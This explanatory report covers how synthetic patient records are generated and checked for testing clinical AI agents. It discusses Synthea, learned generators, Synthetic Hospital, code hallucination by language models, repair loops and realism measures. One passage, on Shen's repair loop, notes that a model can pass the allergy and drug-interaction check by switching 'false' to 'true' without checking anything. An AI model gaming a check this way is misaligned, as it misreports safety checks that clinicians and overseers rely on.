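| Diabetes | ConditionOnset | Type 2 diabetes begins | Checkup |
| Checkup | Encounter | Wait for the next routine visit | Measure_HbA1c |
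| Measure_HbA1c | Observation | Record a random value from 6.5% to 9.0% | Metformin if the value is at least 7.0%, otherwise End_Checkup |
| Metformin | MedicationOrder | Prescribe metformin | End_Checkup |
| End_Checkup | EncounterEnd | The visit ends | Done |
| Done | Terminal | The module ends | none |

In the module's JSON file, the third and fourth states look like this:

```json
"Wait_One_Year": {
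  "type": "Delay",
  "exact": {"quantity": 1, "unit": "years"},
  "distributed_transition": [
    {"transition": "Diabetes", "distribution": 0.01},
    {"transition": "Wait_One_Year", "distribution": 0.99}
  ]
},
"Diabetes": {
  "type": "ConditionOnset",
  "target_encounter": "Checkup",
  "codes": [{
    "system": "SNOMED-CT",
    "code": "44054006",
    "display": "Type 2 diabetes mellitus"
  }],
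  "direct_transition": "Checkup"
}
```

If 10,000 patients reach the age of 40 and none die, about 100 of them develop diabetes in the first year, and 1% of the remaining 9,900, or about 99, develop it in the second. The chance of avoiding diabetes in all ten yearly draws is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so after ten years about 9.6% of the patients (956 people) have the disease. This is slightly less than 10% because people who already have diabetes can't develop it again.

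The charts show fewer cases because the "target_encounter" line delays the diagnosis until a visit. Routine visits typically come every one to three years, depending on age. If everyone has one every two years, most recently six months before the ten years end, the 91 or so people who developed diabetes at the tenth draw haven't seen a doctor since, and only about 865 charts contain the diagnosis. An agent that finds no diabetes in the other 91 charts has read them correctly, even though the simulated patients are ill. A tester therefore has to decide whether the ground truth comes from the simulation or from the exported record.

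The dates differ too, because Synthea currently records only the date of diagnosis, according to its documentation. If Ruth's diabetes began in April 2013 and her next check-up was in October, her chart would date the diabetes from October.

At the check-up, 80% of the possible HbA1c values are 7.0% or higher, so if all values are equally likely, about 692 of the 865 diagnosed patients get metformin. The other 173 get no treatment and no further test, because the module ends there. Giving them follow-up care would require adding a loop that leads to another visit.

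Long-term drugs such as metformin need one more setting, "chronic", which makes Synthea stop the old prescription and issue a new one at every routine visit. Ten years of the same tablet then appear as a chain of orders. An agent that counts orders without checking their status could conclude that the patient takes several drugs.

### Where the codes come from

This module contains Ruth's SNOMED CT code because its author typed it there. Synthea copies the code into the chart of every patient diagnosed through that state, and the exporter turns the short name "SNOMED-CT" into the web address that FHIR requires. Laboratory tests get their LOINC codes and drugs get their RxNorm codes in the same way.

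This makes the coding very consistent. Two patients who pass through the same state get the same code, whereas two real hospitals might choose different ones. The codes are usually valid, since authors can look them up, but a mistake affects every patient who passes through the state. Synthea's change log, *Releases*, lists "RxNorm fixes" for version 2.5.0.

A valid code may also have a narrower meaning than the author's label for it. In one example from the project's documentation, a state named "Appendicitis" has the SNOMED CT code for a *ruptured* appendix. A validator would accept the code, but a search for the ordinary appendicitis code would miss the patient. Similarly, the code in the documentation's metformin example, 860975, is for an extended-release tablet.

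Synthea's vocabulary is small because module authors choose codes one at a time. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a cohort of 23,072 patients from Synthea 3.4.0, whose processed records contained 20.6 million events but only 1,893 distinct codes. The full vocabulary must be somewhat larger, since the researchers left out procedures and most outpatient visits, but it would still cover only a small fraction of SNOMED CT.

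The same pattern appears in the codes for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common in smokers. In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) found two SNOMED CT codes for it among 1.2 million Synthea patients from Massachusetts. The official US quality measure for the disease lists 20 ICD-10 codes. The two coding systems divide diseases differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an agent tested on these patients needs to recognise only two codes for the disease.

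Developers have found some ways to add variety. Since version 2.6.0, a module can select codes from a value set instead of using a single fixed code. The US government also ran a competition to improve Synthea, and the $40,000 first prize went to the Medication Diversification Tool, according to *Synthetic Health Data Generation to Accelerate Patient-Centered Outcomes Research*. The tool finds the products that contain a given ingredient and weights them by how many patients report taking each one, so that a module no longer prescribes the same product to everyone.

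### Which diseases Synthea covers

The project began with the ten most common reasons for Americans to see a primary care doctor and the ten conditions that cost them the most years of life. Diabetes is on both lists. Chen and colleagues counted 38 modules in 2019. Synthea's wiki now gives a count of over 90, and *PySynthea*, the Python version of the program, has more than 240. The larger figure probably includes submodules, which are reusable pieces that other modules call.

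Brown University's *Synthea Modules Used in the Generation of SyntheticRI 2026* lists 83 modules used to generate a synthetic population of Rhode Island. Their subjects range from ear infections and gout to kidney transplants and homelessness. Synthea treats type 2 diabetes as part of metabolic syndrome, which has one module for the disease and another for its standard care, so no module is titled "Diabetes". Ten modules are specifically about military veterans.

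Modules vary in detail. MITRE describes the appendicitis module, the first one written, as minimal, and the COVID-19 module as probably the largest. Many rarer diseases have no module, and hyperthyroidism, a common thyroid disorder, had none when MITRE researchers looked for a test case in 2024. A patient can't develop a disease that no module contains, so a chart without hyperthyroidism isn't evidence that the simulated doctors considered it and ruled it out.

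### What the exporter writes

When the simulation ends, the exporter writes one file per patient. In FHIR, each file is a transaction Bundle with the Patient resource first, followed by conditions, results and orders, roughly grouped by visit in date order. Hospitals and doctors go into separate files because many patients share them, and whoever sets up the server has to load those files too.

MITRE's sample HbA1c result, 6.38%, has the same status, code and unit as Ruth's first result. The exporter fills in required fields but few optional ones. By default, it also keeps only ten years of history, so an illness that the patient recovered from at 20 may be missing from the chart at 50. Testers can turn off this limit, but the files will be much larger.

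Synthea's *HL7 FHIR* lists support for US Core up to version 6.1.0, while HL7 publishes a version 9.0.0 profile for medication orders. A record that conforms to the version Synthea used can fail a check against a newer one.

The exporter can also add clinical notes if the user switches on US Core, but the notes contain little beyond the coded data. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) prints the text for one Synthea patient. Under "Active problems", it lists prediabetes, pneumonia and coronary artery disease alongside completed higher education, a due medication review, and both part-time and full-time employment. The researchers had a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite such text as prose. The model wrote sentences about the patient's name and address but left the medical problems as a list.

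The simulation contains no clinical reasoning for a note to report, so more fluent writing wouldn't solve the problem. In the small diabetes module, a patient with an HbA1c of 6.9% leaves without metformin because of a threshold in a file. A real doctor might have discussed diet or worried about kidney function, and written that down. A task that requires an agent to find such a reason in the notes needs text from another source.

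### Seeds and repeatable populations

Synthea makes all the random choices in a run with a random number generator, which starts from a number called a seed. The command `run_synthea -s 21 -p 100 Utah "Salt Lake City"` sets the seed to 21 and requests 100 living patients from Salt Lake City. Synthea's *Developer Setup and Running* states that the same seed and the same version of the program should produce identical populations. Synthea also writes its version number and the seeds into the text of the Patient resource.

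Synthea documents a `-s` option for setting the seed, so Rane is wrong to list seeds as a feature that a German adaptation added because the original lacked it. Randomness caused trouble in older versions, and the notes for 2.6.0 mention work to make runs more reproducible.

A seed alone doesn't guarantee the same patients. Synthea normally simulates up to the current day, so running the same command a month later would simulate an extra month. Changing the modules or the age range also changes the result. For a set of test questions about diagnosis, *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) specifies the exact revision of Synthea's code, the Java version, the state (Florida), ages 0 to 90, all disease modules, ten years of history and a reference date of 24 August 2025. The reference date is especially important for tasks like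 Ruth's, which depend on the age of a result.

With all this fixed, researchers can share a dataset by sending a few lines of settings instead of the output, which Rane has seen reach 50 GB.

### What a module author can and cannot express

A module can represent almost any sequence of events that an author can break into steps. The chance of a disease can depend on age, sex or another condition, and a delay can follow a uniform, normal or exponential distribution. Authors can also change a treatment rule and rerun the same population to see how the results would have differed, which is impossible with real records.

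Writing a module is slow, however. The one for allergic rhinitis (hay fever) takes 300 lines of JSON. Kramer, Mathur and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development* that clinicians and Synthea experts usually have to write modules together, because few people know both fields. The MITRE team asked three language models from mid-2024 for a hyperthyroidism module, with no further guidance. All three gave wrong SNOMED CT and RxNorm codes. GPT-4o also left out the delay at the start, so every patient would have had the disease from birth. Those models are well behind today's, but reviewers should still look for these kinds of errors.

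Appenzeller, Terzer and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data*, instead took the rules from cancer registry records of 1,441 German patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their software counted how often one treatment followed another and turned those frequencies into the weights of a Synthea module. Treatment paths varied so much that the team kept only each patient's first operation, first drug therapy and first course of radiotherapy, so the module's patients can't have a second operation, although some real patients do. The team also left incomplete registry cases in the data, so the module produces incomplete synthetic cases at a similar rate.

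Module writers also have to build in the links between diseases. Modules share information through attributes, which are named values attached to the patient. Suppose a separate kidney module gives 5% of people kidney disease without checking whether they have diabetes. Only 5% of the 9.6% with diabetes, or about 0.5% of everyone, would then have both. In reality, the overlap would be larger because diabetes damages the kidneys. One missing link is easy to fix, but 90 modules form about 4,000 pairs, and nobody has checked them all against real data.

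Synthea simulates each patient separately, so patients can't infect one another and a clinic never fills up. Its module framework also has no state for withdrawing a result, so a module can't produce Ruth's mistaken HbA1c with its "entered-in-error" status. Version 2.6.0 added a way to edit records during a run, including an editor that puts errors into children's growth data. A tester who wants withdrawn laboratory results would have to write a similar editor or change the exported files.

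Guidelines also make the records more uniform, because module authors mostly model the care that guidelines recommend. Chen and colleagues found that Synthea's screening rates were much closer to reality than its treatment outcomes, and they attributed the difference to Synthea's lack of departures from standard care.

### PySynthea

The original Synthea is a Java program, but most machine-learning researchers work in Python. In 2026, two developers at the company TietAI rewrote the simulation engine in Python and named the new version PySynthea. It reads the original module files unchanged, uses the same weekly step, and exports FHIR R4. Researchers can generate patients inside a Python notebook and examine the results as tables without writing files to disk.

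The medical content is therefore the same, including the diseases that no module covers and the codes typed by hand. The engine is new, and *PySynthea* warns that it may handle unusual transitions and guards slightly differently. Its developers treat the Java version as the reference but haven't published measurements of how often the two differ. Teams reporting results on PySynthea patients should say so, and shouldn't assume that a seed from the Java version will produce the same people.

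### Moving Synthea to Germany

HiGHmed, a group of German university hospitals and their partners, needed test patients for a national research network. The network has its own FHIR profiles, which play the role US Core plays in the United States. HiGHmed asked the company Medblocks to adapt Synthea, and Rane's account shows how much of the program is specific to the United States.

Synthea has a tool named Flexporter that renames and rearranges fields in the exported records. This works for profiles close to US Core, such as the British ones. For the German profiles, Flexporter could replace the address that states which profile a resource follows, but not much else. German patients need a health insurance number in place of a Social Security number. US Core records a death in a field of the Patient resource, but the German profiles require a separate Observation. That Observation gives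 the last time the patient was known to be alive, and hospitals create a new one at every admission and discharge. The German profiles also cover a patient's consent to research, which Synthea had never simulated, so Flexporter had no consent data to convert.

Medblocks therefore changed the modules and the engine and rewrote the FHIR exporter. The modules needed work because their disease rates come from American sources, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and their RxNorm drug codes are American too. The choice of diseases also reflects American priorities. Federal agencies paid for much of the development, including modules on opioid use, and the agency that runs Medicare supported Synthea partly to simulate insurance claims.

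HiGHmed also wanted faulty records to test whether its software would catch them. Medblocks made some by damaging the format, for example by misspelling a field name. Its developers made others by writing modules that produced impossible medical histories, such as a man's pregnancy, a second appendectomy, or a drug given three weeks after death. Synthea ran these like any other module and exported the resulting records as valid FHIR, because its engine doesn't check whether a history makes medical sense.

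The project shows that Synthea can produce records in a German format. It is less clear whether the patients fall ill and receive treatment as Germans do, because Rane does not compare them with German disease rates or prescribing. A hospital in another country that tests an agent on Synthea patients should likewise ask whether they resemble local patients in illness and treatment, even if every resource conforms to the national profile.

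## How do learned models and language models produce records?

Synthea's module authors have to write in every disease and every link between diseases. Learned generators take both from real charts.

An early example, medGAN (2017), uses a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks. The first turns random numbers into fake records, and the second estimates which records in a mix of real and fake ones are real. Training adjusts the first network until the second does little better than guessing. In medGAN, a record is a row of numbers with one column per code. Ruth Calder's row would contain a 1 for type 2 diabetes, a 1 for metformin and zeros in almost every other column, with no information about when anything happened.

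Newer generators work like language models. They treat a chart as a sequence of tokens (short units that stand for an event or part of one) and learn to predict each token from those before it. To make a new record, a program draws a token from the model's predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it draws the token that ends the record. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) lists PromptEHR, HALO, CEHR-GPT and RawMed as prominent examples. Sequences keep events in order, can be short or long, and can contain the same test many times.

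These models can match real data closely, but Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) point out in *Synthetic Hospital* that learned generators reproduce only what clinicians documented. Unlike a Synthea chart, a chart from one of these models has no simulated patient behind it, so testers lose one of the main advantages of synthetic patients, the ability to look up what the record leaves out.

### What a generator can memorise

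Learned generators also carry a privacy risk, because a model can memorise a chart and reproduce it later. To create an extreme case, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal trained a small model on only 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and kept training it long past the point where developers would normally stop. Given enough of a training patient's history, the model reproduced the next 100 tokens almost perfectly. It did much worse on patients outside the training set, and giving it more of their history hardly helped.

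A more realistic training run showed much less memorisation. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained the same kind of model on 228,508 patients. Even when given long histories, it predicted the next tokens only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better for training patients than for others. The researchers also tried to extract depression diagnoses by giving the model the shortest opening of each chart that was unique to that patient and letting it continue. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with depression and 16.8% for other patients with it.

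A correct prediction may only mean that the patient's care was typical. To separate memory from ordinary prediction, the team trained another copy of the model with a random label, A or B, at the end of every chart. Nothing in a patient's illness predicts the label, so the model can recover it only from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others. It had memorized a little about its training patients, but the attacks couldn't reliably expose any one of them.

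That result applies to one small model and a few kinds of attack. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to recreate a patient's history when the attacker knows more about the patient, and a relative or an insurer may know a lot.

Average scores can also hide a few badly exposed patients. The developers of all four generators named above tested whether an attacker could tell who was in the training data, but Stibbe and colleagues found the tests too different to compare. For example, CEHR-GPT's test ignores the order of events, while HALO's always labels the closest half of the patients as members of the training set. A hospital should therefore check the risk to individual patients before releasing a generator's output. Synthea's users can skip this check because its simulation uses no patient's chart.

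### From events back to FHIR

Even a perfect event sequence isn't a FHIR record. Stibbe and colleagues prepared their data with ETHOS, a set of rules for turning hospital tables into tokens, and it drops much of what an agent test needs. Ruth's chart would change as follows:

| Ruth's FHIR record | After conversion to tokens | What a converter must supply |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c of 7.9% | The test, and which tenth of all training values the result falls in | An exact value |
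| 6 September 2022 | A rough interval since the previous event | A calendar date |
| Metformin 500 mg tablet (RxNorm 861007) | A code for metformin in ATC, an international drug classification | Product, strength and dose |
| Status "final" | No equivalent | A status |
| Link to Encounter/2001 | Position in the sequence | Identifiers and references |

Whoever writes the converter has to make up the contents of the last column, and those choices can change the right answer to a task. Suppose one tenth of the training values lies between 6.8% and 7.6%, and the task is to order a follow-up for anyone at 7.0% or above. The model generates only the range, so the converter picks the exact value and thus determines whether the patient needs the follow-up. Every result will also have the status "final" unless the converter adds withdrawn ones.

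Other generators keep more detail than this, but they still output a sequence or a set of tables, which must then be converted to FHIR. Real hospital data may need the same conversion. *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR*, for example, reformats a sample of the Boston database so that it can be used with FHIR tools.

### Synthetic Hospital: from exam questions to a graph

Park and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted charts with realistic prose and known answers that they could publish without restrictions, so they used no patient records. They started with 7,003 practice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph, called a vignette, and offers several possible answers. The question's author has already decided the patient's diagnosis, so the researchers can build on it.

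The researchers sent each question to Kimi 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model returned the diagnosis behind the correct answer, the diagnoses behind the wrong answers, and any other conditions in the vignette. It also listed findings, such as symptoms, laboratory values and drugs, and rated the relevance of each from "key" to "distractor". After merging duplicates, they had 9,623 diagnoses and 36,620 findings.

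A program then stored all this as a knowledge graph, a network of linked items, with each question linked to its diagnoses and findings. Kimi added 52,082 links between findings and diagnoses and labelled each with a type, such as "highly suggestive" or "rules out". It also divided the vignettes into standard chart sections, under instructions to copy the text word for word.

Nearly all the ground truth comes from the graph, so its quality matters. Before the team built it, a physician listed 119 relationships between diagnoses that it should contain, such as the one between diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The finished graph contains 111 of them (93%). The automatic method found 96 (81%), and the other 15 are there because the team added links by hand. Nobody has yet measured how many links in the graph are wrong.

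### From questions to patients

Each question describes one visit, and a program groups the visits into patients without using a language model or random choices. Two questions can belong to the same patient if the sex matches, the ages are close, and the smoking and drinking histories don't conflict. The maximum age difference ranges from 2 years for children to 10 years for people over 60. A new question must also share a diagnosis with at least one question already in the group, not counting diagnoses associated with wrong answers.

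A group can have up to three visits if all its main diagnoses are acute, five if any is chronic, and eight if the chronic diagnoses involve several organ systems. The program produced 1,268 patients from 5,602 questions and left out the other 1,401, which had no suitable partner or didn't give an age and sex. The 331 patients with eight visits account for almost half of all encounters.

Kimi writes nothing for the chart until this point. It then makes up a profile for each patient, with an occupation, chronic conditions, allergies and home medications, and puts the visits in order and dates them. A program assembles the notes by copying sections of the vignettes, and adds earlier diagnoses to later notes so that each visit appears to follow from the last. Kimi then rewrites the opening history in most of the later notes to mention previous visits, without adding new findings. Finally, a physician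 reviews the results for plausibility.

This order protects the ground truth from mistakes in the text. If a language model writes a chart and someone then labels the text, any mistake in the text can end up in the labels. In Synthetic Hospital, most reference answers come from the graph, so a mistake in the text can't change them, though it can make the chart disagree with them. The order doesn't protect against extraction errors. If Kimi misread a question, the error is in the graph and affects everything built from it.

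The notes also contain invented material. Park and colleagues record the source of every section, and 28,433 of the 59,964 (47%) have no source section in a vignette. These are mainly one-line reasons for the visit, along with allergies, family histories and similar sections filled in from the profile.

### Patient 1973

One patient in the released data, a 58-year-old man with the identifier 1973, shows how the steps fit together. He comes from three questions:

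| Visit | Patient in the question | Main diagnosis | ICD-10-CM code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department, month 0 | Man of 52 with diabetes and high blood pressure, in shock with abdominal pain | Perforated appendicitis with septic shock | K35.890 |
| Emergency department, month 8 | Man of 58 on metformin and sitagliptin, confused and passing a lot of urine | Hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, a crisis of extremely high blood sugar | E11.01 |
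| Intensive care, month 16 | Man of 58 with diabetes and kidney disease, with a fever and too much carbon dioxide in the blood | Acute hypercapnic respiratory failure | J96.02 |

The program could join these men because all three have type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury, and because the limit for their age group is seven years. All three main diagnoses are acute, so the group closed at three visits. Kimi then gave the combined patient a profile with diabetes, high blood pressure, stage 3b kidney disease and six home medications. The note for the second visit lists the appendicitis, dated 15 January 2020, among his problems.

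The profile also gives him a previous appendectomy, although his first visit is for a perforated appendix. These could both be true, because the stump that surgeons leave behind can become inflamed, but this complication is rare. The reference answer for his abdominal scan includes stump appendicitis, which appears to have entered the case through the invented profile.

The graph supplies the ground truth for several tasks. When the task is to list the patient's diagnoses, the reference answer contains the three in the table. It omits diabetes, and mentioning diabetes doesn't affect an agent's score. When the task is to summarise the chart, the reference answer lists at most 20 key findings. Patient 1973's list reaches that limit before the third visit, so an agent gets no credit for reporting the findings of his respiratory failure, the most recent and most dangerous of his illnesses.

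Park and colleagues load the finished records into a simulated hospital that serves FHIR R4 resources. It has tools that an agent can call and access rules for different roles.

### How the records get their codes

Kimi suggests an ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis, and a program looks it up in the official US table for 2025. Of 53,746 diagnosis mentions, 83.2% had a suggested code that the table lists as billable. For the rest, the program searched the table by name, and found a code under the same name for 0.2% of all mentions and under a similar name for 4.3%. If the search failed, the program kept the suggested code and flagged it as unconfirmed (7.3%) or left the diagnosis without a code (5.0%).

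The results look worse if each diagnosis counts only once. Of the 9,623 distinct diagnoses, 75.9% have a code from the table and another 14.6% have a flagged code. The rarer diagnoses were evidently harder to code.

Looking up a code confirms that it exists, but not that it fits the patient. Patient 1973's appendix had perforated, but the record uses K35.890, which in ICD-10-CM means acute appendicitis *without* perforation or gangrene. The code passes the lookup because it is real and billable. The error doesn't affect an agent's score for listing diagnoses, because the grader compares only the first three characters, K35. It would matter in a task about complications, where the code and the note would support different answers.

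For SNOMED CT, the program discards every identifier that Kimi proposes and searches by name. It first looks for an exact match. For diagnoses, it then tries the standard map between SNOMED CT and ICD-10-CM. Next, it accepts a nearly identical name. If these steps fail, it uses SapBERT, a model that converts medical names to lists of numbers so that software can find the name closest in meaning. With this process, 88.0% of diagnoses and 97.5% of findings have a SNOMED CT code.

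Those percentages measure coverage, so they include wrong matches as well as right ones. The last step accepts fairly loose matches, with similarity as low as 0.70 for diagnoses and 0.65 for findings, where identical names score 1. Park and colleagues don't report how many matches are correct.

Coverage is much lower for LOINC, at 1,009 of 3,488 laboratory findings, or 28.9%. The program removes values, units and words such as "elevated" from each finding, then looks for a LOINC test with the remaining name. This works for "elevated serum sodium", which names a test, but many findings are conclusions. For example, "anion-gap metabolic acidosis" is a doctor's interpretation of several blood results, while LOINC has codes for the individual tests. SNOMED CT has codes for such conclusions, so most of the findings without a LOINC match still have a code.

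The low figure therefore comes partly from how exam questions are written, and better matching software wouldn't raise it much. An agent can find every HbA1c result in a chart like Ruth's by searching for LOINC code 4548-4, but in Synthetic Hospital a search by LOINC code could miss many kinds of laboratory finding, and the agent would have to read the notes. Park and colleagues also describe no mapping to RxNorm, so a tester who wants drug orders like Ruth's might have to add those codes.

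### How often language models invent codes

Discarding Kimi's SNOMED CT identifiers was justified. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models produce identifiers that don't exist when they assign SNOMED CT codes to medical phrases in real discharge summaries, the letters that hospitals write when patients leave. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. The full set has 272 summaries from MIMIC-IV, and the researchers used 68 of them for testing.

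Born and colleagues ran each model in four ways. In the first, the model received the phrases and only had to supply the codes. In the second, it also had to find the phrases and give their exact positions in the text. In the third, it indicated which occurrence of each phrase it was coding instead of giving positions. The fourth added retrieval, in which a program searched SNOMED CT for each phrase and the model chose from the five closest concepts. They counted a code as invented if it was missing from the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT.

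| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Find phrases and positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Find phrases only | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Find phrases, with retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The number before each slash is the share of all output codes that were invented, and the number after it is the share of distinct codes that were invented. Without retrieval, models invented 11 to 19% of all codes and 19 to 55% of distinct codes. The share of distinct codes is higher because models repeat common, correct codes many times but usually invent a different code each time. If a model writes the correct code for diabetes 90 times and invents ten different codes once each, 10% of its output is invented, but so are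 ten of its 11 distinct codes, or 91%. The share of all codes is the better guide to how many entries in a dataset would be faulty. When the share of distinct codes is high, the dataset's vocabulary would be less varied than it looks, because many of its unusual codes would be fictitious.

Blood tests caused the most trouble, especially those with short abbreviations such as MCV and RDW, which measure red blood cells. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a LOINC code for these instead. For MCV, the LOINC code was sometimes the correct one, 787-2, and sometimes one for the size of a tumour.

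Most of the invented codes would be easy to catch. The study's tables show that at least 96% of them broke SNOMED CT's format rules, usually because the check digit was wrong. Retired codes are harder to spot because their check digits are correct. Without retrieval, retired codes accounted for another 4 to 5% of the distinct codes.

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but the models often chose real codes that were wrong. Born and colleagues measured F1, a score that combines the share of output codes that were right with the share of reference codes that the model found. F1 was 19 to 23% with retrieval and 44 to 61% when the models found the phrases and wrote codes from memory. Retrieval did somewhat better than memory on another measure, based on how much of the text had the right code, but no model scored above 15%.

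The search may explain much of this. It compared phrases only with SNOMED CT's full formal names, which can look unlike a doctor's abbreviations, and no test offered more than five candidates. Giving partial credit for codes with similar meanings raised the retrieval scores from 12–15% to 41–45%, so many of the wrong codes were close in meaning to the right ones.

The researchers also have a conflict of interest, because most of them work for Emtelligent, which sells a product that competes with language models at this task. They used that product to re-annotate the test set, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to remove annotations it marked as wrong. They acknowledge that this favours their own system, which scored 90%, so the accuracy comparison is weak evidence against the language models. The counts of invented codes are more trustworthy, because whether a code exists in SNOMED CT doesn't depend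 on who annotated the text.

A better search tool can help. *Infherno* (Frei, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns clinical notes into FHIR resources and can query a terminology server as it works. On ten anonymised English hospital documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 104 medication entries, all with correct codes. With the same tool, GPT-5 gave codes for 63 entries and got only 42 right, so having a search tool doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. Drug names are also easier to look up than abbreviations from a blood panel.

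### Validate-and-repair loops

Developers can also have a model correct its own mistakes. In a validate-and-repair loop, a program checks the model's output and sends back a list of errors, and the model tries again until the output passes or the program reaches a limit. Infherno's agent works similarly. It builds each resource with a Python library that returns an error if the structure breaks FHIR's rules, so the agent can fix the problem before it finishes.

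Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, measured the effect on three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model filled in fields such as a diagnosis code, a procedure code and a drug frequency for 320 short clinical scenarios. The prompt already explained the format and gave two examples. Of the 960 outputs, 89.0% passed every check at first, and 99.0% passed after repair. The first round of repair fixed most of the errors, and the third and last round fixed no more.

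Almost all the errors were in notation. The models wrote BD for "twice a day", as British doctors do, where the format required BID. They also wrote CPT_74140 for the procedure code 74140. Some of the remaining failures were due more to the checks than to the models. One output used mg/kg/hour, an ordinary unit for a drug infusion, but Shen's list of only five permitted units didn't include it.

Shen's program checks the format of codes but doesn't look them up, so an invented code passes if it has the right format. The program also requires two fields, one for allergy checks and one for drug interaction checks, to be "true". A model that writes "false" gets an error message, and it can then pass by changing the word to "true" without checking anything.

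A loop can also test medical content. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, generated 60,000 patients with 98 diseases from medical knowledge alone. A language model writes each record in stages: an outline of the disease, then the patient's background, symptoms and examination results. After each stage, a program checks that events are in order, measurements are physically possible, and the disease fits the patient's sex and anatomy. A language model then looks for contradictions that are hard to express as rules, and the generator rewrites any section that fails. Checks like these could catch an HbA1c of 63% or a pregnancy recorded for a man, both of which can pass a FHIR validator. The records aren't in FHIR, so a tester would still have to convert and code them.

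Repair can also replace an error that software can detect with one that it can't. Suppose a model gives Ruth's diabetes the nonexistent code 44054007, and the loop's terminology server rejects it. The model might then return the correct code, 44054006, or the code for type 1 diabetes, 46635009. The server would accept either one because both exist. It is safer for a program to look up the code from the name of the diagnosis, as Park and colleagues do for SNOMED CT, and to send doubtful matches to a person.

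## How closely do synthetic patients resemble real ones?

A synthetic record can pass every check in a repair loop and still not resemble any real hospital record. Researchers compare synthetic and real patients at two levels. Record-level realism is how plausible a single chart is as one patient's record. Population-level realism is how closely a set of synthetic patients matches the frequencies and correlations found in real patients.

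A dataset can have realistic individual charts but unrealistic population statistics, or the reverse. If a developer copies Ruth Calder's chart 1,000 times and changes only the name and address, any one of the charts could convince a doctor, but no clinic has 1,000 patients with the same age, disease and HbA1c. If the developer instead takes 1,000 real charts and shuffles each diagnosis among the patients, the number of people with each disease stays exactly right, but some men are recorded as pregnant and some toddlers as having dementia.

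Synthea has had problems both across its patient population and within single charts. LeGrand, Hodges and Fabian found that it gave every asthma patient the same inhaler, regardless of age. Each prescription usually looks normal on its own, so a reader would have to compare many charts to notice the problem. Doctors who reviewed Synthea's modules also found errors within single charts. According to Synthea's *Medications prescribed before they were actually available* (2017), the lung cancer module prescribed paclitaxel, which US regulators approved in 1993, without checking the date. A simulated population could therefore have the right number of lung cancer patients and still include one who took paclitaxel in 1970.

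### Frequencies, pairs and predictions

The simplest population-level measure is the marginal frequency of each diagnosis, meaning the share of patients who have it, regardless of their other conditions. Rare diseases need a relative comparison as well as an absolute one. If 0.1% of real patients and 0.3% of synthetic patients have a disease, the gap is only 0.2 percentage points, but the disease is three times as common in the synthetic set. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports that among 3.7 million usable patients produced by a learned generator, common diagnoses, drugs and procedures had about the right frequencies, but rare ones tended to appear too often.

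A second measure is co-occurrence, or how often two diagnoses appear in the same patient. Researchers often express it as an odds ratio. For diabetes and hypertension, this is the odds of hypertension among people with diabetes divided by the odds among people without diabetes. A value of 1 means the two diseases are unrelated.

Researchers can train a discriminator, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell real patients from synthetic ones. They can also train a prediction model on synthetic patients, test it on real ones, and compare its performance with that of a model trained on real patients. For both tests, they usually report the AUC, a score on which 0.5 means the model does no better than guessing and 1 means it is perfect.

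Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, applied all these measures to seven generators. Their main real dataset was MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, with 58,976 intensive care admissions. They represented each patient as a row of ones and zeros covering 1,773 groups of diagnoses. For comparison, they also made a deliberately crude dataset by drawing each diagnosis at random at its real frequency, independently of the patient's other diagnoses. Some of their results are below, with odds ratios converted from the published logarithms.

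| Dataset | Largest gap in any diagnosis's frequency | Odds ratio, diabetes and hypertension | Discriminator's AUC | Loss of AUC from training on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients (MIMIC-III) | – | 3.4 | – | – |
| Crude random dataset | 0.4 points | 1.0 | 0.494 | 0.287 |
| CorGAN, a learned generator | 4.8 points | 3.2 | 0.720 | 0.078 |
| medGAN | 14.3 points | 2.4 | 0.913 | 0.063 |
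| Synthea | 72.1 points | 36 | 0.999 | 0.149 |

The crude dataset matches the real frequencies of diagnoses almost perfectly, and the discriminator did no better than chance at telling its patients from real ones. Yet its diabetics are no more likely than its other patients to have hypertension, and it was the worst of all the datasets for training a prediction model. The discriminator missed the problem because it was a logistic regression, which adds up a separate weight for each diagnosis. Such a model can't detect wrong combinations of diagnoses when each diagnosis has the right frequency. A score near chance therefore shows only that the particular discriminator used found no difference.

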